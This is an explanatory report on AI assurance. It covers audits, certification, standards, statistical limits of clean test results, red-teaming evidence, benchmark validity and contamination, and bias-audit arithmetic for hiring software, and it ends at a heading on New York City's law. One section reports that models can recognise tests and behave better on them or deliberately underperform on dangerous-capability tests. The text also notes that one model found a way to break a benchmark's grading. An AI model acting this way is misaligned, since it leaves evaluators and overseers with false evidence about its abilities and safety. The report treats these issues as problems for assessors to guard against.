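# AI assurance techniques and trustworthy AI tools as instruments of AI governance

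## What AI assurance is

AI assurance is the work of measuring and evaluating an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and telling other people how far they can trust it. Developers do some of this work on their own products, and customers, specialist firms and public bodies do the rest. The methods range from a questionnaire about likely harms to a mathematical proof. Governments care about assurance because a rule about AI has little effect if nobody can find out whether a system meets it.

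Suppose a company offers a hospital a model that reads chest X-rays and flags those that may show early lung cancer. The hospital cannot inspect the model because the company runs it on its own servers. Even if the company handed over the files, the radiologists would find millions of numbers and no explanation of how they lead to a diagnosis. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the UK government's unit for data and AI ethics, divided this difficulty into two problems in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). The information problem is finding out whether the system deserves trust. The communication problem is getting the evidence to the people who will rely on the system, at a level of detail they can follow.

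### The five parts of an assurance exercise

If the hospital hires an assessor, the assessor needs a **claim** to check, meaning a statement that could turn out to be false. An assessor could test "The model flags at least 90% of confirmed lung cancers in adult patients", but "Our model supports better care" is too vague. The wording of the first statement also makes clear that it doesn't cover children or false alarms.

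The **criteria** are the benchmarks the assessor judges against. In this example, they include the 90% threshold and the legal requirements for medical devices. Choosing criteria takes as much care as applying them. As CDEI pointed out, a performance test can show that a system meets its stated requirements, but not that those requirements were sensible; most accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than coding or testing errors. The 90% threshold, for example, is not enough on its own, because a model that flagged every X-ray would meet it.

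For **evidence**, the assessor runs the model on 200 old X-rays from patients who doctors later confirmed had cancer, and the model flags 184 of them. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an assurance standard from the IAASB, the accountancy profession's international standard-setter, distinguishes how much evidence there is (sufficiency) from how good it is (appropriateness). Two thousand X-rays from a hospital with newer scanners and younger patients would provide more evidence, but it would be less appropriate.

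Then the assessor has to exercise **judgement**. The result of 92% is above the threshold, but with only 200 cases the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 87% and 95%, so the model may still fall short. A person with some expertise has to decide whether to ask for more X-rays, accept the result or narrow the conclusion.

The last part is the **report**. Accountants distinguish two strengths of conclusion. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states an opinion directly, for example that the model meets the target. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less checking, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is wrong. A manager who reads "nothing came to our attention" as "we found that it works" overestimates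 how much assurance the report provides.

CDEI took a slightly different list of five elements from accountancy. It replaces the claim with the subject matter, combines the judgement and the report into a single "conclusion", and adds a relationship between three parties: the one responsible for what is being examined, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) shortens the process to three verbs: measure, evaluate and communicate.

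### Who checks, and what to call it

The usual terms for who does the checking come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards bodies. First-party assurance is a check by the organisation that provides the system. Second-party assurance is a check by someone with an interest in using it, such as a customer. Third-party assurance is a check by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the system. A consultant who works on behalf of the developer and under its control is still doing first-party work, because who controls the work matters more than which firm carries it out. Likewise, the assessor in the example is a second party if the hospital directs the work.

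Several other terms build on this one.

- **Evaluation** is the broadest. It covers any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it, whether or not anyone has set a pass mark.
- An **audit** compares what the auditor finds with requirements that someone fixed before the audit began, and reports how far the auditee meets them.
- **Conformity assessment** means demonstrating that specified requirements are met, by whatever mix of testing, inspection and certification suits the case.
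- **Certification** is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets the requirements. When the provider makes the statement itself, the correct word is declaration.
- **Accreditation** sits one level up. An accreditation body confirms that the certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial, or in CDEI's phrase, it exists to "check the checkers". In the UK that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

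So if the company shows the hospital a certificate, the hospital should ask who issued it and who accredited the issuer. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

Writers on AI use these words inconsistently, especially "audit". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, treat audit as one major element of assurance. They say audits examine a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and aim to find fault, while assurance also examines the process that produced the outcomes, continues through the system's whole life, and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word in this broader sense in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They think an audit of a leading AI company should cover its governance,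 its information security and the systems it uses only internally, and they use "assurance" to mean the confidence that such an audit produces. CDEI had complained about the loose usage years earlier. Its blog post *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) proposed "compliance assurance" for checks against an existing standard and "risk assurance" for open-ended questions about how a system works and whom it might harm. It argued that independence is essential for compliance assurance but only useful for risk assurance.

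Many of these differences are only about labels, but two have consequences. First, Kim and colleagues want the assurance team to work with stakeholders to reduce risks. They cite accountancy as the basis for their terms, but the IAASB excludes consulting from assurance, with good reason, since an assessor who helped to design a fix would later have to judge their own work. Second, Kim and colleagues define a third party as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include another department of the same company, which the ISO/IEC definition would exclude.

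The other difference is whether assurance can succeed when it finds a system unfit. Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, define assurance as a process "ensuring" that a system's outcomes are valid, trustworthy, ethical and fair, among other things. On a strict reading, assurance succeeds only if the system turns out well. Under the UK definition, an exercise that finds the X-ray model unfit is still successful assurance, and this meaning is more useful to a buyer. It also seems best to use "assurance" for the whole activity and "audit" for the kind in which an assessor judges against set criteria and reports a conclusion.

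### The techniques on the UK government's list

The UK government has published two overlapping lists of assurance techniques. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of case studies that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched in June 2023, names eight. The 2024 guidance names six, including one that is not in the *Portfolio*. DSIT arranges its techniques by stage of a system's life, from scoping to retirement, but a buyer may find it more helpful to sort them by what the assessor mainly looks at.

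| Mainly examines | Technique | What the assessor does | Listed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model | Bias audit | Checks inputs and outputs for unfair bias | Both |
| Model | Performance testing | Measures performance against quantitative requirements set in advance | Portfolio |
| Model | Formal verification | Uses mathematical methods to establish whether a requirement holds | Both |
| Whole system | Conformity assessment | Shows, before a product goes on the market, that it meets requirements | Both |
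| Whole system or organisation | Certification | Attests, as an independent body, that a product, service, organisation or person met a standard | Portfolio |
| Organisation | Compliance audit | Reviews whether a company follows its own policies, outside rules and the law | Both |
| Organisation | Risk assessment | Identifies what might go wrong, including damage to the company's reputation | Guidance |
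| Effects on people | Impact assessment | Anticipates effects on equality, human rights, data protection or the environment | Both |
| Effects on people | Impact evaluation | Looks back at those effects once the system is in use | Portfolio |

The boundaries between the nine techniques are rough. Performance testing can cover a whole product as well as a model alone, and DSIT's own definition of conformity assessment includes testing and certification. Data gets surprisingly little attention. Only the definition of a bias audit mentions input data, yet DSIT's chart of which technique suits which stage recommends bias audits only from the development stage, after developers have gathered and prepared the data.

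The techniques also differ in how much they leave to opinion, and CDEI placed them on a spectrum. Impact assessment is at one end because it concerns future harms that nobody can observe yet, and formal verification is at the other because the assessor can state exactly the property being checked. Techniques from one end cannot replace those from the other. The hospital could not learn the X-ray model's error rate from a workshop about possible harms, or formally prove that the model treats patients fairly. It would want a performance test on its own patients, a bias audit across age groups and sexes, and a review of how the company handles updates and complaints.

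### Why assurance needs standards

A technical standard is a written, agreed way of doing something, which lets different people expect the same thing of a product or process. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develop standards by consensus, and their use is generally voluntary. The UK government distinguishes five kinds, four of which are directly relevant to the hospital's problem. Terminological standards define words such as "bias". Measurement standards specify how to calculate an error rate. Process standards describe how an organisation should manage its systems, and performance standards set the level a system must meet. The fifth kind covers interfaces and data formats.

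Without shared standards, two competent assessors can examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one counted missed cancers per patient and the other counted them per X-ray. The buyer then has no way to choose between the two conclusions. The government's guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". CDEI had made the same point in 2021 about the AI "audits" then on sale, which it thought were closer to advisory work because they relied heavily on the auditor's own judgement.

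The slogan does not fit easily with the government's own list, which includes risk and impact assessments, neither of which has a pass mark. One solution is to check the procedure. An assessor can verify that a company asked the right questions, consulted the people affected and acted on the answers, even though nobody can verify a forecast of harm. DSIT also accepts criteria drawn from regulation, ethical guidelines and an organisation's own values, alongside standards, though results mean less to outsiders as the criteria move from regulation towards the organisation's own values.

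Standards that set a pass mark for performance are the hardest to agree on. CDEI doubted that universal performance standards were attainable, because acceptable risk varies so much with the setting (a medical system needs far higher accuracy than most), and it advised standards bodies to begin with measurement and process. ISO/IEC 42001, a prominent AI standard, is a process standard for managing AI. The hospital would learn something from a certificate against it about how the company manages AI, but not how many cancers the model misses.

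### Assurance, governance and binding regulation

Assurance produces evidence, and people then have to decide how to use it. When the assessor reports a detection rate of 92% with a wide margin of error, the hospital's managers must still choose whether to buy the model, refuse it, or allow it only alongside a radiologist who also reads every X-ray. These choices belong to governance, which CDEI defined broadly as all the means by which people shape and control the development, use and effects of AI. By that definition, assurance is itself a governance tool, the one that supplies information to the others.

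Binding regulation is the part of governance that companies must obey. A medical device regulator can keep a product off the market even if a hospital wants it, a power that an assessor lacks even after writing a damning report. Regulators use assurance to check whether companies follow the rules, and some, such as the UK's data protection regulator, carry out audits themselves. Legal duties also give companies a reason to undergo checks they might otherwise avoid.

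### From the accounts to the algorithm

Financial audit is the oldest model for AI assurance. Shareholders cannot go through a company's books, so an outside accountant examines the financial statements and reports on whether shareholders can rely on them. Other fields, including quality management and cyber security, easily adopted this structure. AI assurance also has roots in engineering. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, traces the term to software assurance and quality assurance. Batarseh and colleagues found that from the 1970s to the 1990s most methods for checking AI dealt with simulations and with expert systems, which apply explicit rules. Work on checking systems that learn from large amounts of data grew rapidly only in the 2010s.

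Safety engineers added the idea of an assurance case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely from within the US Department of Defense, defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. For the hospital, "this model is safe to use here" would break down into smaller claims: that the model is accurate on these patients, that radiologists notice when it errs, and that someone retests it after each update. A critic can then challenge any one of them. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, took this method from safety-critical fields such as aviation and, as Computer Weekly reported, applied it to claims about the ethical properties of AI systems.

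The UK government began to treat these separate traditions as one field in 2021. CDEI's roadmap, published that December, found that the necessary elements were in place but the market was fragmented. It called for work on demand, supply, standards, a profession of assessors, regulation and independent research. In March 2023, a white paper on AI regulation set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest decisions) and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. To achieve these principles, the white paper pointed to "tools for trustworthy AI", meaning both assurance techniques and technical standards. The phrase can also refer more narrowly to software or templates that help people build, test or document a system to a stated standard.

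The portfolio followed in June 2023 because companies had told CDEI's researchers that they often did not know which assurance techniques existed, even when they wanted to assure their systems (CDEI, *From principles to practice*, 2023). DSIT said that including a case study was not an endorsement. The introductory guidance came out in February 2024. In it, the UK government noted that the country had no statute specific to AI. Companies still had to obey data protection and equality law, but the guidance placed no new duty on them. Proposals on the quality of assessors came in 2025.

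## Testing how a system behaves

In a behavioural test, an assessor gives a system inputs and examines its outputs. The assessor doesn't need to understand how the model works inside, so testing is the obvious first choice for a system whose workings nobody can interpret. The hard part is knowing how far the results apply beyond the test.

### From a claim to a result

Suppose a national health service offers patients a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and patients use it a million times a day. The supplier's claim that it "gives safe advice on doses" is too vague to check, so the assessor picks something countable, such as the share of conversations in which the chatbot recommends more than the maximum daily dose on the label. Like the 90% threshold for the X-ray model, this measure is not enough on its own, since a chatbot that refused to discuss doses would score perfectly.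 *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote on software assurance, notes that clients leave many of their expectations unstated.

Next the assessor needs inputs, and the best source is a random sample of the questions patients really ask, with extra questions about the most dangerous drugs so that the test includes enough of them. Test designers often use whatever questions are easy to get instead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 published tests of language models and found that 12% used only such convenient datasets, while another 27% used them in part. One of its examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it handles larger numbers.

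The assessor then runs the system as patients will encounter it, with the same model version, hidden instructions, filters and drug database. They may ask each question several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Testers sometimes depart from the real set-up for good reasons. When OpenAI compared its GPT-6 Astra model with rivals on computer tasks that encourage misbehaviour, it used a generic set-up without the extra protections its customers normally get. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant OpenAI did not test the system its customers use.

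A pharmacist could grade every reply, but a program that looks for an exact answer, or a second language model used as a judge, is cheaper. Graders make mistakes, and these matter most when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, a perfect chatbot will still get about 30 flags in 3,000 conversations, and the pharmacist will have to read those.

Finally, the assessor estimates the margin of error and writes down the limits of the result: which version they tested and when, in which languages, on what kinds of question, and what counted as a failure. Only 16% of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

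### Benchmarks, red teaming and field trials

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule, which anyone can run on many systems to compare them. In **red teaming**, people or programs try to make the system fail and change their approach as they learn what works. In a **field trial**, real users do real work with the system while the assessor watches.

Red teaming is good at showing that a failure is possible. If a tester can repeatedly get a chatbot to recommend a fatal dose, the claim that it never does so is false, however many benchmark questions it has answered correctly. A red team that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out only one trial. To repeat the trial, a different tester has to start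 from scratch.

The value of a red team's failure also depends on how often it would have succeeded against an unsafe system. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break the chatbot is nine times as likely if the chatbot is acceptable as if it is unsafe, which is strong evidence from a single attempt. If another team also breaks 90% of unsafe models but breaks 85% of acceptable ones, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable model. These figures are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, because developers almost never publish the rates. To find out how often a red team breaks unsafe models, a developer has to try the same attacks on a model it knows to be unsafe, which scientists would call a positive control.

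Field trials have the most realistic inputs, but they are slow, they expose real patients to the system's failures, and they may record too few conversations to include a rare failure. It can also be hard to tell whether the advice was right, since a patient who got bad advice may never report it.

### What a clean result proves

The X-ray model missed 16 of 200 cancers, which was enough to estimate its error rate. The chatbot should fail much less often, and the assessor may see no failures. That result would limit how high the failure rate can plausibly be, though the rate could still be above zero.

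Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance that one conversation passes without a failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent conversations all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor finds the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, since at any higher rate it would be even less likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to **3/*n***. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this kind of bound to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Medical researchers use it to bound the rate of complications they have not yet seen in any patient.

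After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the chatbot could still fail once in every 1,000. At a million uses a day, that could mean up to 1,000 overdose recommendations daily. The test can't show whether the true number is far lower, or even zero.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to tests of different sizes, three of which match real test sets in Kaur's review. The last two columns give the chance that a system with a known failure rate would pass with no failures.

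| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a million uses | Chance of a clean pass if the system fails 1 time in 1,000 | Chance of a clean pass if it fails 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 78% | 98% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | 12% | 81% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | under 0.01% | 37% |

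Kaur uses figures like these both to defend and to criticise benchmarks. A system that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all of 299 independent tests, and seven of the eight test sets in the review are at least that long, so they are adequate for detecting common failures. They are orders of magnitude too small for rare and catastrophic ones. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Kaur thinks that in such cases developers should stop building bigger benchmarks, say openly that test results cannot show the failure rate is low enough, and name the other evidence they rely on.

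Comparing two systems takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a new version has halved a 1% failure rate, an assessor needs about 3,700 prompts for each version. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, the chance is only 23%.

A grader that misses failures also weakens the bound. If it misses one overdose in five, the upper bound on the true failure rate after 3,000 conversations with no flags is about 1 in 800 rather than 1 in 1,000.

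### Why the bound is usually too optimistic

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the same mix of inputs as real use, but neither assumption holds often.

Test writers usually produce many prompts from a few templates. If the chatbot handles "How much paracetamol can I take for a headache?" correctly, it will probably also handle the version about toothache, so the second question adds little. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are. With 25 prompts per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 conversations then provide only as much information as roughly 880 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1,000 failures a day to about 3,400. Kaur treats this calculation as an approximation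 and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for formal reports. If a run has no failures, every result is the same, so the assessor has to assume a value for ρ instead of measuring it.

Developers' reports often leave out the information readers need to make these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. Readers can't put these numbers into the 3/*n* formula as they stand. A bare "0%" is even less useful, because it may be rounded down from a figure such as 4 failures in 1,000. Kaur looked at nine published disclosures and found only one result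 with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials, though the sample was too small to show how common the problem is.

Making a test larger does not make its inputs more like real use. Kaur compared the wording of two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This is partly by design, since the prompts imitate attackers and most users are not attackers, and Kaur could not find a large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Still, the difference means that an assessor cannot infer a limit on the failure rate in ordinary use from a clean result on these prompts without some reason to think the two are linked.

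A single failure rate becomes less informative when a system faces attackers, because an attacker who finds a phrase that produces a dangerous answer can send it repeatedly, whereas a patient may type such a phrase only once, by accident.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Even a large and representative test may measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues define **construct validity** as how well a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and AI researchers have a similar problem with "reasoning" or "harmlessness". In the review, 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only about half of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

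In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them. They sorted the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and set aside eight that had technical problems or barely separated the models. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order and agree with each other more than with reasoning benchmarks. But safety benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and avoiding bias often disagreed with others that had the same label. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to agree with one another, and this shared scoring method predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

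The clearest example is BBQ, a bias benchmark whose accuracy score also depends on how well a model reasons. One question is roughly this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Model rankings based on this score agree more closely with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. The score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a buyer may mistake better reasoning for greater fairness.

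The experiment supports a milder conclusion than that of *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because evidence for their validity is lacking. Desai and colleagues point out that safety may consist of several distinct things, so two sound benchmarks could disagree. They also found that OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, behaved as it should. Its results agreed with those of other tests of that problem and not with those of tests of general ability. A buyer would do better to ask for evidence about the particular benchmark than to reject all benchmarks.

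Benchmarks can also leave out part of their subject, which researchers call a lack of content validity. In an example from *BenchBrowser* (2026), a programming test that consists mostly of Python questions shows little about other languages. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points to a much more serious gap, citing an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against the list of model capabilities in the EU's AI Act. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The last of these gaps has begun to close. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (October 2026) described InnovationEval, a new benchmark that tests whether AI can automate AI research.

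### Equal scores, unequal work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a model's score is the share of the requirements for a human employee's work that its output meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. They still consider 65% a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise the work if a person had submitted it.

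In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Astra scored 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

One reason for such gaps is that a single index hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee showed this for an earlier pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led narrowly on the index, but it was clearly ahead in mathematics and behind in software engineering. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement.

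The 17-point gap between the two models could also change with a different set of tasks, since the October version of the test had only 11, all from one organisation. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and biology. A hospital or a bank that wants to know which model suits its work has to test both on that work.

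### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of how well AI writes software. Each of its 500 problems pairs a real bug report from an open-source project with hidden tests that a correct repair should pass. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after having three software engineers check each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

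The first was grader error. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests checked for details that the bug report never mentioned. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used any other name would fail. OpenAI chose these problems because they were hard, so the percentage doesn't apply to all 500. But even if the rest were perfect, about 82 problems were close to unsolvable, which would limit a model without inside knowledge to a score of around 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

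The second reason was **contamination**, which happens when a model's training data include the test questions or answers. The problems came from public code that many developers train their models on. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, and Google's model reproduced one repair when it was given little more than the problem's reference number.

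The two faults reinforce each other, because a model that has seen the original repair already knows the name that a badly written test demands. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did solve 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Near the top of the scale, a higher score increasingly meant that the model had seen more of the answers. OpenAI has a stake in this judgement because it competes on these scores, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also rates the benchmark as flawed. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced reviews of eight other benchmarks in *The Epoch Brief*. One was approved, three were found to have flaws, and four came with too little information for a verdict.

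Private questions reduce contamination but make it harder for outsiders to check the questions' quality. They also don't solve the grading problem, since a model can find loopholes in a scoring rule without having seen the questions. Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra found a "creative way to break" Epoch's board-game benchmark.

### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

Some safety claims rest on a low test score. A developer may say that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, and offer as evidence that the model failed when testers asked it to. But models also fail because of unclear instructions, missing tools or too little time. Researchers call the work of getting a model's best performance **elicitation**, and poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

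When Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Human testers can make the same mistake. A positive control helps here too, by testing the procedure on a model known to have a dangerous ability. If the procedure can't bring out the ability in that model, failing to find it in other models is little evidence that they lack it.

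### Models that recognise a test

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that AI models can recognise some tests and behave differently in them. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave better than usual on a safety test.

When a model behaves differently in tests it recognises, its results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and more testing doesn't fix this. Suppose the chatbot recognises 90% of the 3,000 test conversations and takes special care in those. Only the other 300 show its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The assessor doesn't know which 300 they are and will still report 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the clean result applies only to its behaviour under test. Kaur argues more generally that when a model chooses one strategy for all the tests it detects,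 the results have a common cause, so thousands of them may reveal little more than that choice.

The positive control becomes less reliable too. If the assessed model detects the test but the reference model doesn't, the procedure will look better at exposing unsafe behaviour than it is. Assessors can make tests harder to detect by building them from real conversations, or check a sample of live use. Some also look for evidence inside the model, which requires the developer's cooperation.

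### Changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version that the assessor tested. The supplier may later replace the model, rewrite its instructions or update the drug database, and any of these changes could introduce a failure that the test would have caught. Shaw gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that sent its customers a new configuration file on 19 July 2024. The company had validated its last code release in February and regarded the file as data rather than code. A flaw in the file crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airlines, and caused damage estimated at over $5 billion.

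A system's use can change even if its software does not. Shaw warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, often with less human oversight, and that the confidence required in them should rise accordingly. A 1-in-1,000 limit on bad advice may be tolerable while a pharmacist checks every prescription. If the health service later lets the chatbot issue repeat prescriptions by itself, the old test result will still be accurate but no longer good enough.

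## Bias audits and impact assessments

A system can perform well on average and still treat some groups much worse than others. Bias audits test for such differences, while impact assessments are meant to identify possible harms before the system is used. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, and Canada has required impact assessments for many automated decisions by federal agencies since 2020.

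### The impact ratio

Suppose an employer uses software to choose which applicants to interview. Of 200 men who apply, the software selects 60, or 30%. Of 150 women, it selects 27, or 18%. A group's **impact ratio** is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so it is 1 for the men and 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60 for the women.

Under long-standing US federal guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called this "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, which can also occur when the ratio is high.

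The auditor also has to ask whether chance could explain the gap. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, the amount by which such a difference typically varies at random:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall rate, 87 out of 350. The gap is 12 percentage points and the standard error is about 4.7, so z is about 2.6. If the software favoured neither sex, a gap at least this large would appear about 1% of the time.

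With roughly a tenth of the applicants, almost the same ratio is very weak evidence of bias. If the software selects 6 of 20 men and 3 of 17 women, the ratio is 0.59 but z is only about 0.9, and chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Selecting two more women would raise the ratio to 0.98. In very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 20,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 30% and 28.5%, z is 3.3 although the ratio is 0.95, which is close to parity. An auditor should therefore report both the ratio and z.

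### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure qualifications. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the test for any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (Burrows's *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, 2026). Software that chose applicants at random would be useless but would have a ratio close to 1. A low ratio might arise because the job really requires a licence that women in the applicant pool are less likely to hold.

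**Missing data** can make the ratio unreliable, because applicants often decline to state their race or sex. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women the software rejected, the women's ratio would fall from 0.60 to 0.45. If all were women it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.28. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for audits published in New York, where 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

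Separate ratios for race and sex can also hide a disadvantage at their **intersection**. If the software selects 40 Black men, 20 Black women, 20 white men and 40 white women from groups of 100 applicants each, the selection rate is 30% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so every ratio is 1. But Black women are half as likely to be selected as white women.

Finally, the result depends on **how the employer uses the score**. In New York, when a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors calculate the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is then 1. But if 15 of the 20 highest scorers are men, an employer that interviews only those 20 will have a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities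 across the whole range of scores, since employers set their own cut-offs.

### Why fairness measures conflict

An auditor who knows which applicants are qualified can also compare the software's mistakes. The table adds invented qualification figures to the first example.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 150 |
| Qualified applicants | 80 | 36 |
| Selected applicants | 60 | 27 |
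| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 18 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 18% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 50% | 50% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 67% | 67% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 17% | 8% |

The software treats men and women equally by two measures. Qualified women are as likely to be selected as qualified men, and selected women are as likely to be qualified as selected men. Yet the impact ratio is 0.60.

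A group's selection rate equals the share of its applicants who are qualified, times the share of qualified applicants the software selects, divided by the share of selected applicants who are qualified. If the last two shares are the same for both groups, the selection rates must differ in the same ratio as the shares of applicants who are qualified, which here are 40% and 24%.

To bring the ratio to 1, the employer would have to select 45 women. If they included half of the qualified women, 40% of the selected women would be qualified, compared with 67% of the selected men. If 67% of the selected women were qualified, the software would select 83% of qualified women but 50% of qualified men. The table's last row shows another conflict, this one between kinds of error, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova analysed in 2017. Better software could reduce the errors, but even perfect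 software would select more men from this pool.

Which measure matters most depends partly on why the groups differ and on how reliable the label "qualified" is. If "qualified" means "rated highly by past managers", and those managers underrated women, software with equal error rates would reproduce their bias. An auditor can calculate every measure in the table, but choosing between them is a judgement about fairness that can't be settled with statistics.

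### What New York City's law requires

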